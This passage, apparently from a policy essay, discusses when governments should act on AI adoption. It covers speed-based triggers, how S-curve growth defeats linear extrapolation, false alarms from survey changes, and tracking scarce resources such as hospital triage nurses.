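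current adoption + yearly growth × years needed to act ≥ 50%

This trigger fires at 44% adoption in the slow country, in year 17, and at 20% adoption in the fast country, in year 1. Both governments then act at 50% adoption.

This rule assumes that adoption grows at a constant rate, but early growth on an S-curve accelerates. On Levy Yeyati's curve with k = 0.8, adoption is growing by 7.2 percentage points a year when it reaches 10%. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 32% after three years, whereas the curve reaches 55%. The rule therefore needs a wide safety margin early on.

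Speed triggers also cause more false alarms. A harmless writing tool can spread very quickly, and a change in survey wording can make adoption seem to jump, as it did when the Census Bureau reworded its question in 2025. The first response to a speed trigger should therefore be inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as a requirement to report which services depend on a model or to test the backup. Regulators could wait for stronger evidence before limiting use.

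In some cases governments should ignore adoption and track the resource that is running out. For hospitals, that might be the number of spare beds, or of nurses who have done triage without AI in the past year. If only 45 hospitals still employ specialist triage nurses, and the college that trains those nurses needs 40 such hospitals to stay open, the government should act, whether AI took two years or twenty to reduce the number that far.
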